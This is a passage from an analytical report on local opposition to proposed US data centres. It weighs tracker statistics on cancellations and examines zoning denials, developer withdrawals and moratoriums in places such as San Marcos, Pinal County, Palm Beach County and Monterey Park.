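Carbon Direct's best-known conclusion, based on seven of the 46 projects, is that the main argument against data centres concerned process and transparency, ahead of water or electricity. People objected to non-disclosure agreements, shell companies that hid the eventual user, and private negotiations before any public filing.

For those seven, Gutierrez collected nearly 500 documents, including council minutes, campaign websites and news articles. Gutierrez used a large language model to help label passages with about 50 codes for arguments, tactics, speakers and stages of the process, then compared how often the codes appeared in each case. Lack of transparency was the leading issue in four: a Google project in Indianapolis, a project in Peculiar, Missouri, and the Warrenton and Pittsylvania County projects in Virginia. In Pittsylvania County it tied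 with worries about health and air quality, because the developer wanted to build a large gas plant alongside the data centre.

Four out of seven cases is weak support for a national conclusion, and Gutierrez says the cases are not statistically representative. They were chosen partly to show a variety of arguments, so the share of cases that any one argument dominates depends on the selection. They also had to be well documented, which could favour disputes about secrecy, because those tend to produce records requests, lawsuits and investigative journalism.

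There are also reasons to question the coding. Peculiar had the highest count for early non-disclosure agreements, with only nine passages, which is a small basis for conclusions. For Monroe County, Georgia, Gutierrez's table of cases lists a multi-party non-disclosure agreement as part of the dominant argument. But according to the text, the agreement people were discussing concerned a different project, and the county had publicly refused to sign it.

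Water has at least as strong a claim as secrecy to be the main concern. The study calls it the "single most cited concern in the public record" and reports that resource worries, particularly water, came up in nearly all 46 cases. Heatmap Pro found that residents raised water in more than 40% of the projects they contested in 2025, more often than any other concern. The findings on water and secrecy are compatible, since water might come up in almost every dispute while secrecy takes up more of the argument in a few.

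An argument can also dominate a debate without determining the outcome. The companion page goes further than the study, claiming that secrecy produces opposition "faster and more durably than any other concern". To support that claim, Carbon Direct would need to compare secretive projects with open ones, including some that were built. Every project on its list was stopped or stalled, and developers also use non-disclosure agreements for data centres that get built.

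#### Who lives near the stopped projects

Gutierrez drew a three-mile circle around each site and compared the residents with the rest of the country, using data from the Census Bureau and the Environmental Protection Agency. The communities were mostly close to average. Their median household income was about $82,000, against roughly $77,000 nationally, and 28 of the 46 had a smaller share of low-income residents than the median American community.

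Only 21 of the 46 communities had a smaller share of people of colour than the national median, although the summary describes them as "slightly whiter" than the country. Fifteen were below the national median for both people of colour and low-income residents, and 13 were above it for both.

Carbon Direct puts more weight on a stricter test, which is whether a community ranks in the top 20% nationally on measures such as poverty. The EPA uses that threshold to flag possible environmental injustice. Only four of the 46 sites met it for people of colour, and only two for low income. If the sites had been scattered at random, about nine might have met each threshold, or somewhat fewer, because taking the median over a three-mile circle moves most places' figures towards the middle. Gutierrez concludes that the communities most exposed to pollution are "almost entirely absent" from the record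 of successful opposition.

This has two possible explanations. Poorer communities may lose more often because they have fewer lawyers and less free time for hearings. Or developers may propose fewer hyperscale data centres there because they look for large, cheap tracts, often farmland at the edge of a metropolitan area. The list leaves out projects that were built, so it can't show which explanation is right. Memphis, where KeShaun Pearson's group has been fighting xAI, suggests that the first is true in some places. Finding out how common that is would require the demographics of every proposed site.

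The political findings have the same gap. Carbon Direct's companion page reports that 28 of the projects were in Republican-leaning counties, 16 were in Democratic-leaning ones, and two were in counties that were close to even. This is good evidence that opponents can win in both Republican-leaning and Democratic-leaning counties, but it doesn't show that they have a higher success rate in Republican-leaning ones, because more data centres may be proposed there.

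#### What the firm sells

Carbon Direct advises developers and investors. The study recommends assessing local opposition before choosing a site, disclosing more, and designing community benefits early. The companion page ends by offering the services of Carbon Direct's Community Impacts team, which assesses opposition before a developer chooses a site and helps design the benefits.

The counts may still be right, and the study is open about its methods and most of its limits. But the firm gains if developers believe that opposition is predictable and that early engagement reduces it. The study offers little support for the second belief, because it has no comparison group of developers who engaged early and got their projects built. Data Center Watch and Heatmap Pro also sell information about the risks of opposition, so all three trackers have a commercial reason to present those risks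 as large and growing, and no obvious reason to help residents choose between tactics.

### The Harvard essay in Fortune

*Harvard scholar* (Mural, 2026) is an essay written for The Conversation, a site where academics explain their research, and republished by Fortune in June. Mural is a senior research associate at the Harvard Kennedy School and follows how local governments respond to data centres. The essay describes examples such as a one-year moratorium in Merrillville, Indiana, and developers' lawsuits against local governments in Michigan and North Carolina. Its only national total is for pending proposals, of which there are more than 1,000. It doesn't provide a fourth measurement of local opposition's results, because it gives no count of blocked projects and no success rate.

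Mural's examples show the range of things local governments have tried, but they can't be added to the trackers' figures as further evidence that projects are being blocked more often.

### From counts to causes

All three trackers start with projects that ran into trouble and then check for local opposition. Data centres are so unpopular that most large proposals that attract attention in 2026 face some opposition, so finding opposition to a failed project is not surprising. As with the Pittsburgh study, tactics that losing groups also used could look effective in the counts even if they made no difference.

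Developers' explanations don't settle whether local opposition stopped a project. In June, Fortune (2026) described a developer that had dropped plans for a 250 MW data centre, blaming changes to zoning ordinances that had delayed construction. Residents had also protested, signed petitions and gone to public meetings. The council may have changed the rules because of the residents, in which case both the opposition and the new rules explain the decision. Or the developer may have had other problems and used the new rules as an excuse. Whoever compiles a tracker still has to put the project in one category.

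Many projects face problems besides local opposition. In February, Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported an analysis by the data firm Sightline Climate, which found that up to half of the world's data centres due to open in 2026 could be late. The causes included limited power supplies, shortages of grid equipment and community opposition. Up to 11 gigawatts of announced capacity due in 2026 showed no sign of construction, although a data centre typically takes 12 to 18 months to build.

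Estimates of delays can also be exaggerated. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that models data centre construction, has objected to sweeping claims about delays to half of the 2026 projects. It has identified several delays and cancellations itself, but it also correctly predicted that other sites would open on time. Finding the causes of delays requires this kind of site-by-site work, because a count of late projects doesn't show whether a developer is waiting for a transformer or for a council decision.

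Many proposals would probably have failed even without local opposition. Peter Freed, formerly Meta's director of energy strategy, told Heatmap that he expected only about 10% of current projects to be completed. This is one person's forecast, but developers commonly pursue more sites than they need. If Freed is even roughly right, residents will sometimes defeat a project that would not have been built. Doing so may still help them, because an approved rezoning can remain in place after the company that requested it leaves, making the land easier to develop later.

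The counts also miss some of what residents achieve. Developers may never apply in a hostile county, and no tracker can list a project that nobody proposed. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) describes local governments that have acted before any project arrived, such as Harpersville, Alabama, which adopted a six-month moratorium after developers approached its neighbours. Heatmap's dollar total leaves out some projects that state moratoriums have stalled. Projects that residents made smaller or quieter are mostly missing too, because they went ahead.

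The counts include some projects that would have failed without any opposition, and they leave out others that opposition prevented or improved. These errors probably don't cancel out. The rise in cancellations is too large and too consistent to be only a result of better record-keeping, and many of the individual cases are supported by a recorded vote. It is much less certain how much of the rise residents caused.

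### How often opposition ends in a cancellation

The most useful figure for a new group would be the share of contested projects that are cancelled. Heatmap Pro's review of 2025 has the closest figure, an estimate that about 40% of data centres facing sustained local opposition are eventually cancelled. At the time, Heatmap knew of 770 planned data centres, and residents were contesting at least 99 of them, or 13%. If 40% of those 99 were cancelled, opposition would stop about 5% of all the planned projects on Heatmap's list.

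The total number of planned projects is uncertain. Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Face 'Arc of Outrage,' But Consultant Has a Plan* counts 3,146 American projects due to start construction between 2026 and 2030, about four times Heatmap's 770. Different rules for what counts as a project, or as planned, could explain much of the gap. By either count, most proposals in early 2026 seem to have faced no sustained opposition that Heatmap could find.

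In October, Heatmap reported that about half of the projects that had met local backlash in 2026 were ultimately cancelled. This may be a real increase from 40%, which would fit with the larger number of cancellations. But the two estimates may not use the same definition, since the earlier one covers projects with "sustained" opposition and the later one covers those that met "local backlash" this year. It is also unclear how Heatmap counted projects that were still undecided in October. If it left them out, the share could be higher simply because cancellations happen quickly and construction takes years.

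The dollar figures suggest that many contested projects are still undecided. Heatmap estimates that roughly $1 trillion of investment now faces meaningful opposition, compared with $260 billion cancelled this year. Even if the $1 trillion includes the cancelled projects, they account for only about a quarter of the contested value. Larger projects might be harder to stop, or they might take longer to resolve.

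The 40% estimate also depends on which groups kept going. Only opposition that lasts for a while counts as sustained, and people are more likely to persist when they think they can win, perhaps because the project still needs a rezoning. Groups that learned in the first week that a data centre was already permitted by right may have given up before Heatmap noticed them. A new group's chances could therefore be well below 40% if its project already has most of its approvals, or well above 40% if an elected board has yet to vote.

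The cancellation rate also doesn't measure the effect of opposing a project. Measuring that effect would require the rate for similar projects that nobody opposed. Freed's forecast can't be fairly compared with Heatmap's figures, because Freed was forecasting final outcomes and Heatmap was counting cancellations soon after the opposition began. The forecast implies that 90% of projects will fail for one reason or another, while Heatmap reports 40% or 50% for contested ones. Even if most projects would fail anyway, opposition might matter a great deal by ending them years earlier, before a developer has bought or cleared the land.

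## Zoning denials and withdrawn applications

Denials and withdrawals made up 12 of the 16 project endings that Relae counted in the third quarter of 2026. Individual cases sometimes show why a project ended, which the trackers' totals can't. Officials usually explain their votes on data centres in public, so it is often clear who changed their mind and when. Withdrawals are harder to interpret because developers decide in private and choose which reason to announce.

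### San Marcos, from first hearing to denial

Highlander SM One, a company registered by the developer John Maberry, wanted to build five data centre buildings of about 76 MW each in San Marcos, Texas. The site covered 200 acres next to a power station, and part of it was outside the city. Maberry needed the city council to annex that part, rezone the land as light industrial, and amend the Preferred Scenario Map, which sets out the kind of development the city wants in each area. The council couldn't rezone the land without first changing the map, so the vote on the map decided the matter.

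The timeline is based mainly on the San Marcos Daily Record's *Council blocks Highlander SM One Data Center zoning*, GovTech's *San Marcos Data Center Loses Key Vote as Hundreds Pack City Hall*, and The Real Deal's *Billion-dollar San Marcos data center revives bid after zoning stalemate* (2025).

| Date | What happened | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | The planning commission votes 8–1 against the project | The council now needs six of its seven votes to approve |
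| Mid-August 2025 | CyrusOne, the expected operator, leaves the rezoning case after a contentious hearing | Maberry continues without it |
| 19–20 August 2025 | The council votes 5–2 in favour | The project fails by one vote |
| October 2025 | Maberry restarts the application | He avoids the waiting period that follows a formal denial |
| 13 January 2026 | The planning commission votes 6–2 in favour | A simple majority of the council is now enough |
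| 12 February 2026 | Opponents hold a town hall meeting | |
| 17–18 February 2026 | The council votes 5–2 to deny the map change | The outcome changes: support has fallen from five votes to two |

In August 2025, five of the seven council members supported the project. It failed only because the planning commission had opposed it in March, which meant that five votes were not enough (San Marcos Daily Record, *Planning and Zoning votes against rezoning for AI data center*). The commission approved the project on January 13, 2026 (Million, 2026, *San Marcos data center talks return*). If the council had then voted as it did in August, the project would have passed with one vote to spare.

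Opponents had five weeks to change that. According to Gutierrez, several water and conservation groups led the campaign, including the San Marcos River Foundation, the Greater Edwards Aquifer Alliance and the Save Our Springs Alliance. At the town hall, a lawyer from the Save Our Springs Alliance described four data centres proposed in the area. The day before the vote, the head of the county government proposed a moratorium on projects that use a lot of water. Hundreds of people came to the council meeting. Texas Public Radio's *San Marcos City Council blocks proposed data center* (2026) reports that 125 people signed up for the general comment period and 57 for the public hearing, and that speakers overwhelmingly opposed the project. Dozens of union construction workers came to support it.

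Council members gave different reasons for their votes, according to the San Marcos Daily Record's *Council denies Maberry data center*. Josh Paselk said that "consensus" in the community had changed his vote, although he worried about the lost revenue. Alyssa Garza said she still didn't have enough information to vote yes. Amanda Rodriguez had opposed the project from the start, and said that the region's groundwater planning couldn't account for data centres. Mayor Jane Hughson, who had voted for the project in August, voted against it. Paselk's statement is unusually direct evidence that residents changed a vote, but the council would have denied the project 4–3 even if he had voted for it.

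The loss of CyrusOne doesn't seem to be a better explanation for how the application ended. Its agreement had expired by December 2025, but Maberry blamed delays for that and said several other operators were interested and were waiting for the zoning. He had an obvious reason to say so, but he also kept pursuing the application for another two months. Power doesn't seem to have been the obstacle either, since he told the council that the grid could supply the site without new generation. The council also had a financial reason to approve the project. City officials expected a $13 million budget shortfall by 2029 and estimated that the project could bring the city $9 million in property taxes.

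Maberry had to wait six months before asking for another map change. On 16 June, two months before that period ended, the council voted 4–3 to ban data centres citywide. Ma (2026) reported in *San Marcos becomes the first Texas city to ban data centers* that Lorenzo Gonzalez, one of the two members who had voted against the denial, revived the proposal for a ban. KSAT (2026) reported that he was initially interested in data centres as a source of economic opportunity for residents.

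The neighbours will probably live near a data centre despite the denial. GovTech reported that three others on the same road were already under construction or close to final approval when the council voted. Maberry had also warned that if the city refused him, the available power would go to a developer outside the city limits, where Texas counties have no zoning.

### La Osa: refused after an 80% cut

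Vermaland, a Phoenix land developer, proposed 59 data centre buildings and a gas power plant on 3,385 acres of rural land in Pinal County, Arizona. The Washington Examiner's *Data center developer cuts 80% of massive Arizona project after backlash* put the cost at $33 billion. Vermaland needed the county's Board of Supervisors to rezone the land for industry and approve a planned area development, a set of rules written for one site. On 16 April 2026, the planning commission voted 7–2 to recommend approval with 33 conditions, according to Mathews in *Massive energy and data center complex advances in Pinal County*.

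The plan already faced extensive opposition when it reached the supervisors in May. Vermaland cut it to 11 buildings, and the board postponed its decision until 26 August. Hundreds of rural protesters packed the planning meetings and the final vote, according to *Rural Arizonans pull together, vote down data center* in the Kiowa County Press. AZBEX, a construction news service, reported 123 letters of opposition and nearly five hours of public comment at the August meeting. The board then rejected the project 4–1.

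Vermaland had also offered to limit its use of fresh water to 600 acre-feet a year, about 196 million gallons, and to pay for the energy infrastructure. The smaller version would still have needed up to 1 GW of power, more than two and a half times as much as the San Marcos project. Holland & Hart's *The Land Use Lesson at La Osa Energy Center* (2026), a law firm's note for developers, attributes the denial to unresolved concerns about water, power and the surrounding land, and to the county's lack of zoning standards for data centres. The county could remove that last objection by writing standards. Graziano's *Arizona county rejects proposed La Osa data center* (2026) reported two days after the vote that the campaign for regulations was continuing.

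La Osa had no named tenant, so it might never have been built at near its planned size. The lack of a tenant doesn't explain the denial, because Vermaland spent the summer trying to save the application and was still asking for approval on the day of the vote. The supervisors stopped the rezoning, but it is less certain that they stopped a data centre that would otherwise have been built.

### Project Tango: a denial that left an older approval in place

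PBA Holdings already had permission for a data centre and warehouses on its site in Palm Beach County, Florida, under plans approved about a decade ago. It wanted to build a much larger data centre for AI, known as Project Tango. The county's *Zoning Application Staff Report* (2026) describes the request as an amendment to the existing approval for about 203 acres. The amendment would have raised the total permitted floor space from just over 2 million to 3.6 million square feet, according to WLRN's *Battle over AI data center developments in Palm Beach County* (2026). The project was expected to draw 600 MW.

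The county's zoning commission approved a version with more data centre space on 4 December 2025. Stet News' *County denial could bolster behind-scenes case against AI data center* (2026) reported that residents packed a town hall meeting on 25 February and that PBA reduced the data centre part from 1.8 million to 1 million square feet in April. PBA also had the April hearing postponed to 15 July, according to WUSF's *Hearing over Palm Beach County's contentious data center has been delayed* (2026). As in Pinal County, the delay gave the developer time to revise its plan and opponents more time to organise.

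When the application came back on 2 July, the zoning commission voted 6–0 to recommend denial, though planning staff had initially recommended approval. The commission argued that a hyperscale AI campus operates more like heavy industry than the ordinary data centres allowed under the site's light-industrial classification, according to WLRN's *'Not compatible': Palm Beach County rejects controversial Project Tango AI data center* (2026). The county commissioners voted 5–1 to deny the amendment after a hearing of about 12 hours on 15 July, according to The Real Deal's *Palm Beach County nixes proposed Project Tango data center* (2026).

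Project Tango faced a dispute between the site's owners as well as opposition from residents. WPB Logistics, which owns part of the site, objected to the April changes, withdrew its consent and went to court to block the July hearing. A judge rejected the request two days before the hearing. The denial ended the application, but even if the commissioners had approved the amendment, the owners' dispute might have delayed or prevented construction.

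The commissioners denied PBA's application "without prejudice", so PBA can reapply without the usual one-year wait, although WPTV reported that a new application would have to meet new county rules on AI data centres. PBA has also challenged the decision, and Stet News' *Project Tango Take 2* (2026) reported that the next hearing would be before a special magistrate. Meanwhile, construction continues under the original plans, so residents prevented an expansion but may still get a data centre. The outcome was similar in East Whiteland, Pennsylvania, where the developers went back to an approved plan for 1.5 million square feet, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Developers revert to 1.5M-square-foot data center proposal in Chesco* (2026).

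### Other refusals in 2026

Several other local governments rejected data centres in the same months:

- On 7 July the supervisors of Prince William County, Virginia, voted against a plan amendment that would have cleared the way for a large data centre, as Williams (2026), in *Prince William County Votes Against Massive Data Center Plan*, reported.
- On 5 August the Kansas City Plan Commission unanimously blocked a 384-foot data centre on top of a historic building downtown. More than 50 residents attended, according to Flores (2026), in *Kansas City officials denied a plan for downtown data center*.
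- In Fredericksburg, Virginia, the city council voted 7–0 after midnight to keep a data centre off a site called the Hylton tract. Potomac Local News' *Fredericksburg Council treats the TOD as a promise, not just a map* (2026) explains that the council treated the city's technology district as a political promise, presumably that data centres would stay inside it.

These proposals had little in common except that each needed an approval that officials could refuse. The Kansas City building would probably have been controversial whatever it contained.

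Nobody had formally proposed a data centre in New Brunswick, New Jersey, although the city is often listed as the site of a cancelled project. Data Center Frontier's *Community Opposition Emerges as New Gatekeeper for AI Data Center Expansion* (2026) reports that a developer had suggested putting a small data centre on a redevelopment site. Local groups were already organised, and the city council removed data centres from the uses allowed there. The article was partly written with AI, so its details may be unreliable. If they are right, residents prevented a data centre before any developer had applied to build one. Acting that early has a legal advantage, because a developer that has not applied is unlikely to have vested rights.

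### How pressure turns into a denial

In San Marcos and Pinal County the decision was legislative, so officials were free to respond to local pressure. Palm Beach County's commissioners had less freedom because they decide such applications in a quasi-judicial (court-like) hearing and must rely on the evidence presented there. Commissioner Sara Baxter had already declared that she would oppose the project, so the county attorney urged her not to take part, according to Stet News' *Zoning Board denies Project Tango AI data center* (2026).

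Paselk could safely tell a San Marcos audience that community consensus had changed his vote. A similar remark from a Palm Beach commissioner might have helped PBA overturn the denial. In its challenge, PBA already argues that the county gave in to "public hysteria", and cites the zoning commission's reversal since December as a sign of impropriety. The county can more easily defend reasons like the one Commissioner Marci Woodward gave at the hearing. WPTV quoted her as saying she was "more convinced now than ever" that this was not the data centre the county had originally approved.

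Residents can help officials refuse a project by putting usable reasons on the record. Two days before the Palm Beach zoning hearing, the environmental law organisation Earthjustice wrote to the county commissioners on behalf of a residents' group (*The County's Consideration of the Proposed Project Tango AI Data Center*, 2026). A retired land-use lawyer also spoke at the final hearing. Three days before a 2025 rezoning vote in Pittsylvania County, Virginia, opponents of a data centre with a large gas plant released a Harvard study estimating that the plant's pollution would cause $625 million in healthcare costs. Gutierrez found that speakers cited the study repeatedly, and the supervisors denied the rezoning 6–1. The study may not have changed any votes, but it gave the supervisors a specific reason to refuse that didn't depend on the size of the crowd.

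The Pinal County supervisors and the San Marcos council each rejected a project that their planning commission had supported, so residents who lose at the commission still have a good chance if the final decision is legislative. But the commission's vote can matter a great deal where local rules require a supermajority to overrule it, as they did in San Marcos in August 2025.

The evidence that officials act out of fear of losing their seats is mostly indirect, though the mayor of Matthews, North Carolina, was unusually open about it. Officials elsewhere also had the example of Warrenton, Virginia, where voters removed all four council members who had approved an Amazon data centre and were still in office in 2024. In San Marcos, council member Saul Gonzales explained his August 2025 vote against the project by saying, "I do listen to my constituents". That could mean he feared them, agreed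 with them or thought it was his job to represent them. Few politicians would admit to fear, so public statements probably understate how much elections matter.

Late concessions did not save any of the three large projects. Maberry said he had halved his planned water use twice, Vermaland dropped 48 of its 59 planned buildings, and PBA cut its data centre by almost half. Gutierrez argues more generally that benefits negotiated under pressure "fail consistently". But the study covers only stopped or stalled projects, so it excludes any that won approval after similar offers.

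### Why developers withdraw before a vote

A developer that expects to lose a vote can often reapply sooner if it withdraws first. A last-minute withdrawal therefore protects residents less than a denial, though both appear to end the project. In 2025, Google withdrew a proposed data centre in Indianapolis minutes before the council's decisive vote. According to Gutierrez, this let Google refile in three months, whereas a denial would have meant waiting a year. Local officials sometimes refuse to allow a withdrawal. In Pittsylvania County, supervisors voted 5–2 against letting the developer, Balico, withdraw, and then denied the rezoning.

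Withdrawing is also fairly cheap at this stage, especially if the developer has only an option on the land. It saves the cost of further hearings and avoids a public defeat that opponents in the next town could cite.

An application listed as withdrawn may still be active, so residents and reporters have reason to check. In June 2026 the city of Lakeland, Florida, accidentally marked the application for a 600,000-square-foot data centre as withdrawn in its online system. The developer had only cancelled a review meeting, and the application was still active, according to WUSF's *Facing intense opposition, data center developer in Lakeland cancels review meeting* (2026).

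#### Citrus County, Florida

Deltona Corporation's withdrawal is the clearest example of a developer leaving to avoid a vote. 352today (2026) reported that Deltona wanted to expand an industrial park in Citrus County by rezoning more than 1,300 acres from residential to heavy industrial use, with much of the land set aside for a possible data centre. It also needed to change the county's comprehensive plan, which guides long-term development. More than 200 residents attended a planning commission hearing on 19 June that lasted nearly nine hours. Deltona withdrew both applications four days later, three weeks before the county commissioners were due to vote. *Developer withdraws Proposed Data Center Project in Citrus County, Florida* (Oladimeji, 2026) reports that the commissioners had refused Deltona's request to delay the vote.

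Citrus County had also passed a one-year moratorium on data centres in May (Tampa Bay 28, 2026). This could have made the site less attractive, but Deltona still took its applications to the June hearing, so the hearing and the approaching vote better explain the timing of the withdrawal. The case is a weaker example of a cancelled data centre because nobody had publicly announced a specific project for the site. Residents mainly stopped a zoning change that could have outlasted the moratorium.

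#### Wake County, North Carolina

Natelli Investments planned a 250 MW data centre in Wake County, with six buildings, each about 70 feet tall, on 190 acres. The project needed annexation and rezoning, and local officials could refuse either. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Data center hate is snowballing* that Natelli withdrew both applications earlier in the year, after residents had campaigned over water, air quality and costs. Natelli blamed zoning changes for the end of the project.

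Natelli's explanation is plausible but incomplete. New rules can require a developer to redesign a site or repeat a review, but a delay doesn't usually end a project that has a committed tenant, secure power and a good chance of approval. Natelli may have lacked one of these, or it may have concluded that the officials changing the rules would also vote against the project. If officials began revising the ordinance before the protests, residents probably had less influence on the new rules than it seems. Local opposition may have caused the withdrawal, but the available evidence shows only that the two happened together.

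#### Project Jarvis, Florida

Project Jarvis was a proposal by Timberline Real Estate Partners for up to 15 million square feet of development on 1,218 acres in St. Lucie County. Baxtel's data centre directory lists it as withdrawn in February 2026 (*Sentinel Grove Technology Park*). The entry mentions local opposition and a new state bill, SB 484, which proposed restrictions on water use and on non-disclosure agreements with local governments. County leaders gave a different account, saying the developer wanted to see what the legislature did before deciding whether to proceed (Hoodline, 2026).

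If the county leaders were right, Timberline paused because of uncertainty about state law, and local opposition was at most one of its concerns. Neither source is strong, and the developer could have used the bill, SB 484, as a polite reason for leaving a hostile county. Project Jarvis is therefore weak evidence for any local tactic, although trackers could reasonably count it as a cancellation. SB 484 has since become law, and data centres of 50 MW or more in Florida now face stricter rules and public hearings.

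#### Henderson County, Texas

Local officials had little power to refuse Diode Ventures' proposed data centre near Cedar Creek Reservoir in East Texas, as in other Texas counties. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the site was in the middle of a subdivision, surrounded by hundreds of homes. The data centre was expected to use 5 million gallons of lake water a day by its fifth year, roughly 70 times the highest estimate for the San Marcos project. Residents were particularly worried about the water, which also supplies the Fort Worth area.

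Diode withdrew in July 2026 and said it couldn't comply with Governor Greg Abbott's standards for data centres. The Office of the Texas Governor's *East Texas Data Center Withdraws After Falling Short Of Governor Abbott's Standards* (2026) adds that Diode found the project did not meet "community expectations". Abbott benefits politically from taking credit, and Diode may have preferred to blame state standards rather than its neighbours. But the governor's position could well have mattered more than any county vote, since a developer of this size depends on state regulators for power and water. Residents may have helped by making the project politically awkward for Abbott, whereas in San Marcos they could put pressure directly on the people voting.

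## Moratoriums and bans

A moratorium temporarily stops officials from accepting or approving any application of a given kind. Unlike a denial, which ends one application, it affects every developer in the area, including companies that have not applied yet. Because a moratorium doesn't reject applications, developers can usually resume theirs when it expires, unless the government has changed the rules.

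### How a moratorium works

The legal basis for a moratorium varies by state. In California, section 65858 of the Government Code lets a city or county prohibit a land use while it studies new rules, without following the usual zoning procedure, if four-fifths of its governing body agree. The first moratorium lasts 45 days. After a public hearing, the same majority can extend it by ten and a half months and then by another year, for a maximum of two years.

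The governing body must also find a "current and immediate threat" to public health, safety or welfare. An emergency pause is therefore risky before anyone has applied to build. Huntington Park, near Los Angeles, adopted one after receiving inquiries about a land use, and a charter schools association sued. The court held that inquiries alone did not justify the pause, according to Abbott & Kindermann's *Mere Inquiries About Potential Land Uses Is Insufficient* (2019). The California Attorney General's *Urgency Ordinances and Ministerial Approval of Housing Projects* (2023) cites the case to warn cities that a pause without the required findings is invalid. A California city that wants to act early is probably safer changing its zoning through the ordinary procedure.

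The wording of a moratorium determines which projects it affects. Some cover every data centre, while others cover only those above a certain size. If a moratorium stops only new applications, the project that alarmed residents can still go ahead, so the clause on pending applications is often the most important. Even a freeze on pending applications may not bind a developer with vested rights.

Officials can use a moratorium to write stricter permanent rules or to prepare a permanent ban. *California cities pull the plug on data centers* (Ortiz, 2026) describes examples of both from October 2026. Oakland's council unanimously approved a 45-day pause, and San Francisco approved a similar one. Santa Clara considered a moratorium and was also working on stricter water and air pollution rules, which would still allow data centres. Los Angeles County postponed a vote on permanently banning large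 data centres from its unincorporated land after receiving an overwhelming amount of public feedback.

A council that passes a permanent ban by ordinance can generally repeal it the same way. A resident of Monterey Park, California, made this point to the city council in April, reminding members that they had all voted for a data centre before voting against one.

### Monterey Park, California

HMC StratCap, a developer with an Australian parent company, wanted to build a 247,480-square-foot data centre in a business park in Monterey Park, a city of about 60,000 people east of Los Angeles. CoStar News' *US data center backlash takes shape in Los Angeles* (2026) gives its capacity as 49.5 MW. The centre would have used three times as much electricity as the rest of the city, and the nearest home was less than 500 feet away, according to Governing's *Voters Deliver a First-of-Its-Kind Rejection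 of Data Centers*. The developer promised a public park and more than $5 million a year in tax revenue.

#### How residents found out

The project had been in the city's planning process for about two years before most residents heard of it, when the City of Monterey Park (2025) gave notice that the council would hear the application on 19 November. The developer's lawyer later pointed out that, by then, city staff had found that the project would have no significant environmental impact and had drafted an ordinance to approve it.

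The developer asked for a postponement five days before the hearing and for another on 3 December. Opposition grew quickly in those weeks. Steven Kung, who lives about 1,300 feet from the site, learned of the project in December, when his husband showed him a social media post by the group San Gabriel Valley Progressive Action. "I was incensed that no one had told me," he said in LAist's *How Monterey Park residents pushed back on a data center*. If the council had voted in November, it would probably have faced a much smaller crowd, so the developer may have lost its best chance of approval by postponing.

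Kung joined No Data Center Monterey Park, which held teach-ins, canvassed and distributed yard signs. Organisers published a petition to the council, *No Data Centers in Monterey Park!*, on Action Network in English, Spanish and Chinese. On 21 January 2026 hundreds of people filled city hall and its lobby to ask for a 45-day moratorium, and nearly 80 residents spoke. The council approved the moratorium unanimously and told staff to draft a permanent ban, which Kung said was more than he had hoped for.

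Council member Elizabeth Yang announced her opposition that night. She said her mother and stepfather lived within a mile of the site, and credited residents with "feeding us good information". As in San Marcos, Texas, her statement is direct evidence that residents influenced a vote, although Yang also had a family reason.

#### What the council passed

Monterey Park's moratorium stopped the city from accepting new applications or processing pending ones. It first applied to the business park, and the council later expanded it to the whole city. In March the council also extended it until 21 January 2027, the longest first extension that state law allows, and put a permanent ban on the June ballot, according to the City of Monterey Park's *Monterey Park City Council Places Data Center Prohibition on June 2 Ballot* (2026).

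Staff then presented three ordinances with nearly the same ban at a hearing on 20 April (*MPK City Council Meeting*, 2026). One was an urgency ordinance that would take effect immediately, another was an ordinary ordinance, and the third would take effect with the ballot measure if voters approved it. LAist's *Monterey Park puts data center ban on June ballot* reported that the city attorney said this combination would give the city the strongest legal footing. Presumably, a court could then strike down one ban without ending the others.

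The ordinances declared data centres a public nuisance and removed them from the city's zoning rules, retroactively to June 2023, before HMC StratCap proposed its project. They exempted server rooms that serve another business on the same site. Without that exemption, the ban could have applied to offices and hospitals.

A resident named Carrie found a possible gap in the draft. A zoning table still listed a "data processing facility" as a permitted use in one office district. The term mattered because Monterey Park staff could approve such a facility in the business park without a council vote if it met objective standards. Carrie raised this at a meeting and in about three emails to the city manager. Staff thought the new ordinances already overrode the table, but they proposed deleting the entry anyway.

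Union members spoke against the ban at the same hearing. Ralph Velador of a regional labourers' council said it was unfair to outlaw projects before anyone had proposed them, and that the city could reject or change a bad one during its normal review. His argument is reasonable for a city that expects to review each project carefully, but residents had just seen a project nearly approved with little public notice.

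Monterey Park's city council banned data centres before voters approved a separate ban in June. The city's *Prohibition on Data Centers* (2026), a state filing from May, records the council's ban as permanent and citywide.

#### Why the developer withdrew

HMC StratCap withdrew its application on 31 March, three weeks before the hearing on the ordinances. In its letter, the parent company cited the city's new restrictions and the coming vote, ArcaMax reported. The developer also said it would not contest the ballot measure, according to LAist's *Developer pulls Monterey Park data center plan after backlash*.

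This was a big change from February, when the developer's lawyer threatened to sue. The lawyer argued that a ban or a long moratorium could amount to an unconstitutional taking of property, and that council members were biased against the project. The City of Monterey Park's *Response to Your February 4, 2026 Letter Regarding Agenda Item 9.A* (2026) replied that the project needed a development agreement and a zone change. Both were legislative decisions, so a court was unlikely to interfere.

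The council could therefore have rejected the project without a moratorium. The moratorium let it respond to residents immediately, without a hearing on the application. The pause also helped the city answer the accusation of bias, because the city attorney could describe it as a general policy rather than a judgement on one developer.

The moratorium alone probably didn't end the project, because an earlier one had failed to. In June 2024 the council paused new land-use approvals in the same business park, and the data centre's representatives objected that a long extension could jeopardise their plans, according to Citizen Portal (2024), which uses software to summarise council meetings. The project was back before the council in November 2025. In 2026 the developer faced a planned ban and a public vote as well as a pause, so it could no longer rely on waiting for the moratorium to expire.

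The 2024 changes did have one lasting effect. The city began to require a development agreement for data centres in the business park, so they needed the elected council's approval. This rule attracted far less attention than the 2026 moratorium, but it left the council free to approve or reject a project when residents objected.

Monterey Park's ban does not apply to its neighbours. Montebello, El Monte and Baldwin Park have adopted temporary moratoriums, and Alhambra has banned data centres in its zoning code. But four industrial cities nearby, including Vernon and the City of Industry, are trying to attract data centres with tax incentives and faster permits. Those two cities have only about 300 permanent residents each, so most of the opposition comes from people who can't vote there.

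### Restrictions adopted before a proposal

Some local governments have acted before any developer applied. Data Center Watch lists several from the summer of 2026:

| Place | Adopted | Restriction | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superior, Wisconsin | 16 June | One-year moratorium | Google had proposed a $2 billion data centre in neighbouring Hermantown, Minnesota |
| Santa Fe County, New Mexico | 30 June | 18-month moratorium on new construction | Officials wanted time to write land-use and environmental rules |
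| Independence County, Arkansas | 10 August | Moratorium through 2031 | Officials cited the limited local water supply |
| Jefferson, Texas | 10 August | Resolution opposing data centres | The governor had just paused new grid connections |

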